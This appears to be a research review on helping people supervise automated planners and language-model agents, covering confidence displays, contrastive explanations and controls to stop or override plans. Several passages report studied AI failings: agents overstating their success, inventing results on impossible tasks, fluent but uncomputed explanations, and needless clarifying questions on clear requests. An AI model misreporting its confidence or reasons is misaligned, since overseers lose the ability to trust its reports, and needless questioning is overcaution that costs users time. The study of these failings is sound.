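Earlier studies disagree about whether showing an aid's confidence helps. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a continually updated display of how confident an aid was in its advice on ice forming on the aircraft. Pilots who saw it followed less of the bad advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. However, Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting it. Graded alarms, which separate "potentially too high" from "too high", have also improved performance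 in studies where people had a second task, possibly because people with less time to check the advice depend more on the label. Graded confidence brought no benefit in two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, in which people classified images by their dominant colour.

A confidence label is most useful when it changes what the person should do. For the drone, a dispatcher would learn little from "somewhat confident" but could use "below 90%, Plan A is the better choice" to decide when to change plans.

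### Trust and usability

Designers sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will put people off a system. The results are mixed.

| Study | How the display showed uncertainty | Trust and usability | Decisions or awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First IMPACT experiment | Together with projections | Both rose | Better decisions |
| Second IMPACT experiment | As a separate addition | Usability appeared to fall | Best decisions |
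| First squad-robot study | Together with projections | Trust gained from seeing the robot's reasoning disappeared | No significant gain in awareness |
| Second squad-robot study | As a separate addition | Trust gained from projections disappeared | Awareness gained from projections disappeared |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Confidence labels | No significant change | No overall change |

Cha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two projects to the time available. Soldiers with a robot beside them need to read its status at a glance, whereas IMPACT participants had about two minutes to choose a plan. This explanation fits the results for decisions and awareness, but it does not explain why the two IMPACT experiments differ on usability. Time pressure may also not be decisive, because in a study by Riveiro and colleagues, operators who had to identify possible air threats trusted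 a decision aid more when it displayed likelihoods.

How the experimenters grouped the information explains more of the pattern. When a display added projections and uncertainty together, people's liking for the projections may have hidden a dislike of the uncertainty. The second squad-robot study separated the two and found a loss when it added uncertainty, and the second IMPACT experiment found something similar for usability. The first squad-robot study is an exception, because trust fell even though the display added both at once.

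People watching the squad robot, unlike the IMPACT participants, had no plan to change, which probably also matters. None of these experiments separately varied time pressure, grouping and the ability to act, so they cannot show which matters most.

### How well language-model agents predict their own success

Unlike the drone's planner, which can count rollouts, a language-model agent often has nothing to count, so people usually ask it how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. After an agent wrote a patch, a second agent using the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

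| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated good patches from bad ones. Estimates made before any work began separated them slightly better, though the differences were not significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. Asking several models did not solve the problem. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A user who takes agreement between models as confirmation would often be misled.

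Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For two of the models, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, although neither difference was significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell about equally for both. A statistical correction fitted to the outcomes reduced that model's average gap between stated and actual success to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt. The corrected reviewer is more like Planner X than Planner Z, because its percentages are accurate on average but the user still cannot tell which patch to inspect.

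Overconfidence also leads agents to take on work they should decline. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models chose roughly rationally given how likely they thought they were to succeed, but they overestimated their chances. Some models, notably several Claude Sonnet versions, learned from their failures to accept fewer contracts and earned more, while others hardly changed. In a separate test on longer programming tasks, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

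Confidence stated at the end of a task can be much more informative than confidence stated partway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on research questions that took many web searches. At the final step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure they tried exceeded 0.60. They attribute this to agents changing direction as they work. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon does little to predict whether its final answer will be right. They therefore recommend using final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their tests than interrupting an attempt.

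The contrast with the programming results may arise because a research agent can check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, while a patch can look complete and still fail tests that the agent never sees. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents on long specialised tasks overestimated their scores on average, but that more information improved their calibration.

Training can also make a planner's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state its confidence at every step, using the Brier score to reward confidence that matched the final outcome. In a simulated household, this cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 points to under 12 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Most of the gain came from recognising difficult tasks at the first step.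 The model was less able to distinguish good and bad attempts at the same task. A drone planner trained this way could warn before take-off that a delivery is risky, but might not notice that a particular flight is going wrong.

An agent may carry on even when it correctly doubts that it can complete a task. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave an agent tasks that were impossible or unclear, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases, but it stopped for the right reason without inventing a result in only 26. Changes to the agent's instructions and control software raised its score on the tasks used to develop them. On new customer-service tasks, a version tuned only to stop was no better at stopping correctly, and its success on possible tasks fell from 59% to 28%. People who see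 an agent's doubts on a display therefore cannot assume that the agent will act on them.

### Robots that estimate their own competence

A robot that simulates its route before setting off can give people a useful estimate of the risk. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an online experiment in which 155 people guided a simulated robot past craters. They could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the run. For some runs, the robot first simulated the route 100 times and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Significantly fewer runs ended in a crater when people received these reports than when they received none. People also abandoned more runs, probably because a low rating warned them of a hard route. Their trust in the robot did not change significantly,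 so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the benefit.

Robots that learn directly from camera images and spoken or written instructions are harder to assess because they may have no simulator. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) is the first study of calibration in such robots. It tests two corrections, one of which combines the confidence from several wordings of the same instruction.

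In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate confidence from how familiar a situation is. They assign a random set of coin flips to each moment in successful demonstrations and train a small network to predict them. The flips average out to nearly zero where many demonstrations look alike, so a large prediction marks a situation as unfamiliar. They then use labelled successes and failures to turn this score into a probability of success. In simulation, handing control to an expert when this probability was low improved success compared with never intervening.

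Improving a robot's confidence estimates can make it worse at its tasks. *CalVLA* (2026) trained a robot's confidence on the outcomes of its tasks. The robot got better at recognising failures but completed fewer tasks on average. A buyer comparing two robots should look at both how well each recognises failures and how many tasks it completes.

### When a stated risk should prompt a human decision

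A planner should ask a person for help when doing so is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption. A fixed rule such as "ask below 80%" works less well because it doesn't account for whether the person can help.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the charging pad in Plan B is broken, and the dispatcher can find out by phone in two minutes. If the pad is broken and nobody checks, the delivery fails and Plan B scores −11. If the dispatcher finds out, the drone can switch to Plan D, in which it waits in a field, and score 81. The call therefore raises the expected score by 0.05 × 92 = 4.6 points, before subtracting 0.4 points for the two-minute delay. The planner should ask the dispatcher to call, even if the chance of a broken pad is only 0.5%. Asking gains nothing if nobody at the pad answers the phone, however high the risk.

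Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a robot that explores unfamiliar ground in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. The robot learned from past missions to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely to work. Twenty people supervised it for ten minutes under each of three arrangements while also checking photographs of objects it had found. The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

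| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 52 | 44 | 39 |

The robot that asked less frequently got more done. Most participants were novices, and the study used only one kind of task, so experts might need a different balance.

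In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) have the robot compare each observation with the range its model predicted to decide when to rerun a projection. The robot calculates the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If that total falls below a threshold, it reruns its simulations and reports its new chance of success. With a threshold of 5%, the drone would make a new estimate if only 2% of rollouts produced a battery reading at least as unlikely as the one observed. Monitoring more readings causes more false alarms. With five independent readings, at least one would fall below the 5% threshold in about 23% of checks even if the model were perfect.

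Some decisions should go to a person regardless of the planner's stated confidence. For example, the dispatcher should decide at the drone's last chance to turn back, because a mistake can't be corrected afterwards. Language-model agents' confidence halfway through a task is a poor guide, so fixed stops before a payment or a deletion are safer than waiting for the agent to express doubt. When the planner does ask for help, it should ask about something the person can find out. It could ask "Is the charging pad working?", which the dispatcher can check by phone, rather than just report that it is "92% confident".

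## Letting people ask why and what if

A dispatcher who has just answered the planner's question about the charging pad may want to ask in return why the drone stops at all, or what would happen if it waited for the wind to drop. The planner can answer many such questions by planning again under a new condition and comparing the result with the original plan.

### Why most questions are contrastive

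People tend to question a plan when it differs from what they expected. A dispatcher who asks "Why does the drone stop to charge?" probably expected it to fly on, so the full question is "Why does it stop to charge rather than fly on?" Researchers call the expected alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, so they may get an answer to a different question. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) retell the story of Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, said that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other targets, but not why he robbed anything.

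Knowing the foil also makes a question easier to answer, because the planner only has to show how the two plans differ, not list everything that led to the first one.

Krarup and colleagues had 15 participants question the plans shown in three videos. Of their 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" and 5 were "how". Seven types of contrastive question, which ask why a plan does one thing rather than another, covered 90% of the total.

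| Type of question | Drone example | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why include this action? | Why does the drone stop to charge? | 75 |
| Why this action here rather than that one? | Why land at the pad rather than fly past it? | 35 |
| Why leave this action out? | Why doesn't the drone fly through the valley? | 17 |
| Why in this order? | Why charge before the delivery rather than after it? | 10 |
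| Why outside these hours? | Why does the drone fly after dark? | 6 |
| Why not earlier or later? | Why take off now rather than in ten minutes? | 6 |
| Why not during these hours? | Why doesn't the drone charge between two and three o'clock? | 2 |
| Other | | 17 |

The participants probably asked about particular decisions because they already understood the planner's model. In an automated drilling project that Krarup and colleagues describe, users first asked how the model worked, then asked about individual actions once they trusted it. A new dispatcher may likewise want to know about the scoring rule before asking about the charging stop.

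### Planning again with the foil

Suppose the dispatcher asks why Plan B stops to charge. The planner can answer in five steps.

1. It identifies the foil, asking the dispatcher if necessary. Here, the dispatcher expected the drone to fly directly to the clinic.
2. It turns the foil into a constraint: the drone must take the direct route and may not land on the way.
3. It adds the constraint to the original problem and searches for the best plan. It finds Plan A.
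4. It checks that the new plan is valid in the original model and compares the two plans. Plan A replaces the flight to the pad, the charging and the second flight with one direct flight.
5. It reports the differences in actions and outcomes: "Without the stop, the medicine would arrive 25 minutes sooner. The chance of arrival would fall from 97% to 85%, and the score from 86 to 79."

The planner's answer depends on the constraint it uses. If the constraint only forbade charging, the planner would produce Plan D, in which the drone waits in a field, and the dispatcher would not learn what would happen if the drone flew on. The dispatcher could then ask a follow-up question, and the planner would add a second constraint to the first.

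A program can forbid an action by deleting it from the list of available actions. It can require an action by giving it an extra effect, such as "the drone has landed at the school", and adding that fact to the goal. The changed problem is still an ordinary planning problem, so the same planner can solve it.

A plan can meet such a requirement without really using the person's suggestion. In a warehouse example from Krarup and colleagues, a user asks why a robot called Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. In the new plan, Tom sets up the shelf, never uses it and carries on as before, so the plan takes 23 time units instead of 20. A stricter version of the method requires the action to be part of a chain of effects that leads to a goal. The resulting plan takes 29 units, and Tom puts a pallet on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. A user who saw only the totals might conclude that the suggestion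 was bad, when the planner had just found a poor way to use it.

The new plan may also differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question, as *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) points out. If the alternative also has the drone take off later, the dispatcher cannot tell how much of the delay comes from the change they asked about. The planner could use the distance measures from diverse planning to pick the suitable alternative closest to the original.

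### XAI-PLAN

*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes XAI-PLAN, an early system of this kind. The user selects an action in the plan, and the system lists the other actions possible at that moment. The user picks one, and the system plans again around it. It saves the plans in a tree, so the user can go back to an earlier one and try something else.

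The answer to a user's question depends on the point from which the planner replans. In one example, two trucks deliver two packages. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so they ask for the second package to go into the first truck.

| How XAI-PLAN plans again | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start, with the user's action required at some point | Swaps the packages and still uses both trucks |
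| From the start, with the action required at a certain time | Swaps the packages and still uses both trucks |
| From the moment after the action | Uses one truck but keeps all the earlier steps |
| Separately for the parts before and after the action | Uses one truck and drops earlier steps that it no longer needs |

The earlier steps can matter a lot. In a version of the problem where one driver starts far from the trucks, planning from the moment after the action gives a plan of 186 time units, which includes that driver's long walk even though the job now needs only one driver. Planning the two parts separately gives a plan of 104 units. If the system showed only the longer plan, the user's idea would look much worse than it is.

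The planner can reconsider everything before the drone takes off, but afterwards it has to start from the drone's current position and charge.

Borgo and colleagues left a user study for later work, so XAI-PLAN shows that the method is workable but not that it helps people judge plans.

### Speed, better plans and user satisfaction

Replanning must be quick to be useful in a conversation. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 planning problems. For each problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the planning time. In a second test, the planner could still find a plan for 20 of 30 problems after 12 successive constraints.

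Some of the constraints led to better plans, including one that was a third shorter than the original. Adding a constraint cannot improve on an optimal plan, so the planner's first answer must have been some way from optimal. Planners often stop at the best plan they can find in the time available, and a constraint can steer the search towards a better one. A dispatcher who asks "why not?" is therefore also checking the planner's search, and the display should make it obvious when the alternative they asked about is better than the recommendation.

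Krarup and colleagues gave 20 volunteers an unfamiliar warehouse plan to question. All of them saw the original and alternative plans side by side. For half, the system also highlighted the differences and the costs. This group asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 for the others, and was more satisfied with the explanations (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3). The difference in ratings was highly statistically significant, but the test appears to have treated each person's several ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty. Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind the planner's choices. The study did not measure whether participants understood the plan correctly or could spot a bad one.

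### Requests that no plan can meet

The planner failed to find a plan for 86 of the 840 questions within the time limit, but it did not prove that any of those requests was impossible. A display should distinguish "no such plan exists" from "the planner found none in three minutes", because in the second case the dispatcher may want to let it keep searching.

When no plan meets every goal, the person needs to know which goals they could give up. Suppose the dispatcher wants the medicine to arrive within 60 minutes, with at least a 95% chance of success, and without using the charging pad. No plan meets all three goals, but the planner can meet any two. The table includes Plan E, the route through the sheltered valley.

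| Goal to give up | Best remaining plan |
|---|---|
| Arrival within 60 minutes | D: 95% chance, 70 minutes |
| At least a 95% chance | E: 89% chance, 45 minutes |
| No charging pad | B: 97% chance, 55 minutes |

The three goals form a minimal unsolvable subset, a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one makes the rest achievable. A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the person could drop to make the problem solvable, with none dropped unnecessarily. Here, each goal is a correction set by itself. If there are several conflicts, a correction set must contain at least one goal from each.

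Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, use conflicts between the user's wishes to answer questions about a plan. In their example, trucks with limited fuel deliver packages, and the user has 11 wishes that produce ten conflicts. When the user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid a certain road, the answer is that two of the packages could then not travel in the same truck. The user can decide which wish matters more without knowing how the planner searches for plans. A preliminary study had encouraging results, but its participants were six planning researchers who already knew the method.

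A task with only 19 goals in Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues' *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) had 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets, far too many to read. A display can show only a few, perhaps starting with the correction sets that give up the least important goals.

Another approach is to name the step the planner cannot reach. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, remove details from the problem until it has a solution, and find the landmarks every solution must pass through. They then restore the details and test the landmarks in order until one becomes unreachable. A taxi service that cannot send one car for four people might explain that new city rules limit a taxi to two passengers.

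In their online surveys, 37 of 39 people chose an explanation that named the unreachable landmark over a list of three failed plans. In a second group of 60, about three-quarters wanted the landmark included, and 44% wanted to see it with one example of a failed plan. These preferences do not show which explanation people understood best.

The user may also propose several actions that cannot all go into one plan. *RADAR-X* can show the conflicting actions and prompt the user to remove one, or list the largest combinations that would work. Checking every combination is slow when the user proposes many actions.

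### Correcting the person's model

Replanning can show that a foil is worse than the recommended plan, but the person may still not see why. They may be missing a fact that is in the planner's model. Model reconciliation looks for the smallest set of changes to the person's model that would make the recommended plan the best one according to that model.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* with the example of Fetch, a robot with an arm and an adjustable torso. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. To carry a block elsewhere, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about these requirements will think the tucking is a waste of time.

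The person's model lacks three facts that are in the robot's model: the robot must tuck its arm before it moves, its torso must be low, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Adding just the first fact to the person's model is enough to make the robot's plan the shortest that works, so the smallest explanation contains only that fact.

In general, let *M* be the person's model, π the plan that is optimal in the planner's model, and *E* a set of changes that bring the person's model into line with the planner's. The explanation is complete if

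cost of π in (*M* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*M* + *E*).

The program starts with the person's model, tries changes, and plans again after each one. It stops when it finds the smallest set of changes that makes π the best plan.

A person can accept a plan after the smallest explanation and still not know enough to change it safely. For example, someone who knows only about the Fetch robot's arm might tuck the arm, then raise the torso again and tip the robot over. A small explanation can also become incomplete when the person learns more about the planner's model, so Chakraborti and colleagues describe a longer kind that stays complete whatever else the person learns.

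### Evidence from a search-and-rescue game

In a follow-up subtitled *An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation with maps of a disaster area where rubble had blocked some paths. In the first experiment, 22 people each explained 12 routes to an imagined teammate with a faulty map. Most of those given no length limit pointed out every difference between the maps. When asked to give as little information as possible, most gave the smallest complete explanation, so people do sometimes explain plans by model reconciliation.

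Then 27 other people played a game in which they judged whether a robot's routes were the best available, using a map that might differ from the robot's. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 to get an explanation. People who asked for explanations nearly always judged the routes correctly, and most said they came to trust the robot more.

The researchers warned players of the game about a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that the robot could not follow, but the robot could follow every route. The explanations also moved the player's map towards the robot's, never the reverse. The results therefore show that people can use correct information about a map, but not that they would notice an error in the robot's map.

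The method also makes strong assumptions about the person. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) both note that its original version assumes the person's model is known. In practice, a planner has to guess what a dispatcher believes. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the method treats the person as perfectly rational, although studies have found its explanations useful. Answering a contrastive question by replanning avoids the need to guess the person's beliefs, because the person supplies the alternative to compare with the plan. The person and planner only need to share a vocabulary of actions and objects.

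### Correcting the planner's model

Now suppose the dispatcher knows of an emergency landing field close to the clinic that is missing from the planner's map. A drone that runs low on charge could land there, and a nurse could fetch the medicine on foot.

If the dispatcher asks why the planner chose B rather than A, replanning gives the same answer as before, which is correct for a map without the field. Adding constraints won't help either, because they can only rule out plans that the planner's model already allows and can't add a place to land.

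Model reconciliation would make things worse. The dispatcher's model contains the field but the planner's doesn't, and the planner treats any fact not on its list as false. The smallest change that makes Plan B look best is therefore to delete the field from the dispatcher's model. The display might then read "There is no landing field near the clinic", which is false. It would be safer to display "The planner's map shows no landing field near the clinic" and let the dispatcher add one to the map. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person might respond to an explanation by having the robot's model updated, but their method changes only the person's model.

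Once the dispatcher adds the field, the planner reruns all its rollouts. Plan A previously failed in 150 of 1,000. In 90 of those, the drone can now reach the field, so the medicine arrives in 940 rollouts. If the walk adds no significant delay, Plan A's score is 94 − 0.2 × 30 = 88.

| Plan | Score without the field | Score with the field |
|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 88 |
| B | 86 | 86 |
| C | 75 | 75 |

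The recommendation changes from B to A. The planner has to recalculate every plan because the field could have helped B as well. In this example, B's failures all happen near the charging pad, too far from the field for it to help.

The dispatcher could also be wrong, for instance if the field has flooded. If the field has a chance *q* of being usable, Plan A's chance of success is 85 + 9*q* percent. Plan A needs more than 92% to score higher than B, so *q* must exceed 7/9, or about 78%. The display could show the new recommendation as "Plan A, if the landing field is at least 78% likely to be usable". A dispatcher who last saw the field a year ago would then have a reason to phone the clinic before changing the plan.

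### Asking in ordinary language

Choosing a question from a menu is slow, and the menu may not include the one the person wants to ask. Fouilhé and colleagues use language models to handle the wording and ordinary planning algorithms to do the calculations. One model turns the user's question into a formal one, such as "Can the plan also include goal X?", and the interface shows the user this interpretation. A separate program works out the conflicts and corrections, and another model turns the result into a reply. A further model suggests questions, because people in a pilot study struggled to think of any.

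The researchers compared this interface with menus and fixed reply templates. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, in which some activities were worth more points than others and not all would fit.

| Measure | Language models | Menus and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score (out of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the highest possible score | 10 | 9 |
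| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

People who used the language models did not score significantly differently from those who used menus and templates, but they found the explanations significantly more helpful. A buyer who relied on user ratings would overestimate how much the chat interface improved the plans. In the language-model group, people who asked more questions also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), though more motivated participants may have both asked more and scored higher. An earlier study had found that people did better with explanations of goal conflicts than with none, so the menus and templates were already a reasonable aid.

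### Computed answers and fluent accounts

A language model can produce a convincing answer with no calculation behind it. Suppose the dispatcher asks why the drone shouldn't fly on, and compare two replies:

- "Flying on would save 25 minutes but lower the chance of arrival from 97% to 85%."
- "Flying on would be too risky because the wind is expected to strengthen over the ridge."

One explanation comes from planning again and comparing the results. Another could come from a language model that was given Plan B and the word "headwind" and wrote a plausible reason afterwards. If the forecast shows a steady wind, that reason is false, but readers can't tell from the wording.

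A computed answer shows what would change if the drone flew on, but not how the planner searched or why it tried one option before another. It also reflects any errors in the planner's model, such as the missing landing field.

A system that uses a language model to word computed answers can misread the question or misstate the result. Fouilhé and colleagues checked for misread questions by reviewing 100 from their study, and found that the system had correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91. In some of the errors, a question that needed a new calculation went straight to the model that writes the replies, so the user would get a reply based on earlier results and might not realise it. The researchers did not measure whether the replies matched the calculations, which they considered beyond the paper's scope. They also switched off the part that turns new wishes into formal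 goals, so the 91% does not cover requests such as "keep away from the school".

Designers can have a program compare every number and action in a reply with the computed result, and block the reply if they don't match. They can test a stated reason by changing that condition and planning again. If the reply gives the headwind as the reason for choosing Plan B, the planner can set the wind to zero and rerun. If it still recommends B, the headwind did not determine the choice. The display should also label any reply that did not involve a new calculation, and show the two plans beside the text so that the dispatcher can check the comparison.

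These tests are harder when a language-model agent makes the plan itself, because there may be no separate planner to run again. The designer can give the agent the same task several times on a copy of the system, with and without the suspected reason, and count how often its plan changes. If a coding agent explains that it chose a slow method because the database is large, it should usually choose a faster one when the database is small. If it chooses the slow method in nine runs out of ten whatever the database's size, its explanation is probably wrong.

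## Giving people ways to edit, stop and override the plan

A dispatcher who finds a fault in Plan B needs more than a stop button, because the medicine still has to reach the clinic. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), who work on robot teams for offshore energy platforms, want supervisors to be able to choose among alternative plans, modify a plan, approve only part of it and redefine its goals. Supervisors also need to be able to pause, stop and take over.

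Each control changes the situation that the planner was planning for, so the planner has more work to do once somebody uses it.

| Control | Drone example | What the planner must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Choose another option | Plan A instead of Plan B | Check that Plan A is still possible from the drone's present position and charge, and update its projection |
| Change a step | A shorter charging stop | Recheck every later step, project the new result and warn of any problem |
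| Add a constraint | Arrival within 40 minutes | Search again, and report which goals conflict if no plan meets them all |
| Approve part of the plan | The flight to the pad, but not the flight onward | Confirm that the drone can wait safely at the pad, and go no further without approval |
| Pause | Hover while the dispatcher phones the clinic | Hold a safe position and show how long the drone can stay there |
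| Stop | Cancel the delivery | Bring the drone to a safe landing and list what it has already done |
| Take over | Fly the drone by hand | Give up the controls completely, but keep projecting and warning |

### Editing a plan

Suppose the dispatcher wants a faster delivery and cuts ten minutes from Plan B's charging stop. The planner checks that the drone still has enough charge for the next leg, then reruns its simulations. The medicine now arrives after 45 minutes with an 88% chance of success, so the score falls from 86 to 79. The planner can also show that Plan E, the route through the sheltered valley, takes the same 45 minutes and has a slightly higher chance of success, at 89%.

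The planner should usually warn about an edit instead of refusing it, because the dispatcher may know something that its model lacks.

The planner may also apply an edit differently from how the person intended. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A display that draws the new path before the aircraft follows it gives the crew a chance to see that it differs from the one they intended. Such a display matters even more when an edit takes effect late. Olson notes that navigation data entered before an aircraft taxis may not affect its path until many hours into the flight.

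In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) let people add, delete, rewrite and split the written steps of a language-model agent's plan. Deleting a step also removed everything beneath it, and some participants asked for an undo button.

### Pausing, stopping and taking over

Pausing a plan can use up the time a person needs to decide. If a hovering drone has 12 minutes of charge and needs 9 to reach the pad, the dispatcher has at most 3 minutes before the drone can no longer get there. The display should count down those minutes and show what the drone will do when they run out.

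European law requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, but a designer still has to decide what stopping means. Cutting a drone's motors in mid-air would be dangerous, so "stop" has to mean landing somewhere safe. A travel agent program that stops after cancelling one flight and before booking another leaves the traveller with no flight. The display should list the actions the planner has completed and show which ones it can reverse. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that physical systems can have consequences nobody can undo.

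A person who steps in late may be unable to rescue the plan. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many failures a language-model agent could have before it called for human help. The agent succeeded every time at crafting a wooden sword with limits of up to five failures. For a stone pickaxe, which takes more stages, success fell sharply once the limit exceeded three, because the agent could get into a state it could not recover from.

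To make taking over safe, a takeover control should disconnect every automatic function that could oppose the person, and show that it has done so. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot commanded a climb while the pilots were trying to keep descending. As Olson explains, pilots at that time could not override this autopilot by pushing on the control stick, and the crew did not realise what was working against them. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

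The person also needs to know where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report an experiment in which operators switched between the cameras of two uncrewed aircraft. Some saw the new picture at once, while others saw the view rise above the first aircraft and descend to the second. The moving view took several seconds longer but helped operators make better decisions about where to point the second camera. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. A dispatcher who presses the button and sees an unfamiliar camera view, for example, may not understand the vehicle's surroundings well enough to control it effectively.

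### Consent and veto

Designers also have to decide what happens when the person does nothing. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, a level 5 computer acts only if a person approves, which is called management by consent. A level 6 computer acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time, which is called management by exception. If the dispatcher is on the phone when the drone is ready to leave the charging pad, the drone waits under management by consent, but under management by exception it takes off once the time for a veto runs out.

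In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto with 12 people, three on each of four displays. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft attacking ground targets. With three of the displays, the operator had to arm and fire every weapon. With the fourth, the computer did both, but gave the operator up to 30 seconds' warning and a chance to veto. Messages sometimes cancelled a target, and the operator then had to prevent the attack.

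When plans changed often, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group whose display suggested schedule changes, but no higher than the other two groups. The veto group and the group with the plainest display hit more cancelled targets than the other two, but the difference was not significant and the numbers were small. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report that participants hit one cancelled target in the sessions with few changes and seven in the sessions with many.

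The veto group also had the best ratings for understanding the current situation. But Mitchell and colleagues based these ratings partly on how long aircraft waited at targets because operators had lost track of them. The computer fired by itself in the veto version, so such delays were less likely regardless of how well the operator understood the situation. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that operators left the firing to the computer without checking it against the latest orders. They advise against this veto design where a wrong action would have severe consequences, as with weapons, but consider it more suitable for reconnaissance.

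Short deadlines are a bigger problem when several actions come up together. Suppose the dispatcher needs 20 seconds to check an action, and two drones' actions come up at the same moment, each with 30 seconds' notice. After checking the first, the dispatcher has only ten seconds left for the second, which goes ahead unchecked. If the dispatcher reaches 70% of actions in time and spots 60% of the bad ones among them, they stop only 42% of bad actions. Under consent, the actions they did not reach would wait for approval.

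Asking for consent does not guarantee an informed answer either. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in which air traffic control instructions led to conflicts. Pilots often approved actions without noticing the conflict, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the conflict lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, a weakness also reported in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999). The pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. A request for consent should therefore list everything the planner will do, including side effects such as a change of speed.

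Asking for consent also takes up people's time. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found that the language models it studied asked for clarification on 82–93% of requests that were already clear. In its example, a user asks an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although there is only one. Acting without asking is also risky. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a single intervention that did not match what participants wanted sharply reduced their trust.

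A sensible rule is to require consent for actions that have serious consequences and are hard to reverse, and to let the planner act unless vetoed where waiting is more dangerous than acting. The drone could turn back from a storm unless the dispatcher objects, but land in a school playground only with the dispatcher's consent. Mixing the two rules can confuse operators, though. Ruff and Calhoun found that operators worked faster on two consecutive tasks when both had a similar level of automation. With mixed levels, some operators acted on a false belief about what the automation was set to do. The display should therefore print "will wait for you" or "will go in 30 seconds" beside each action.

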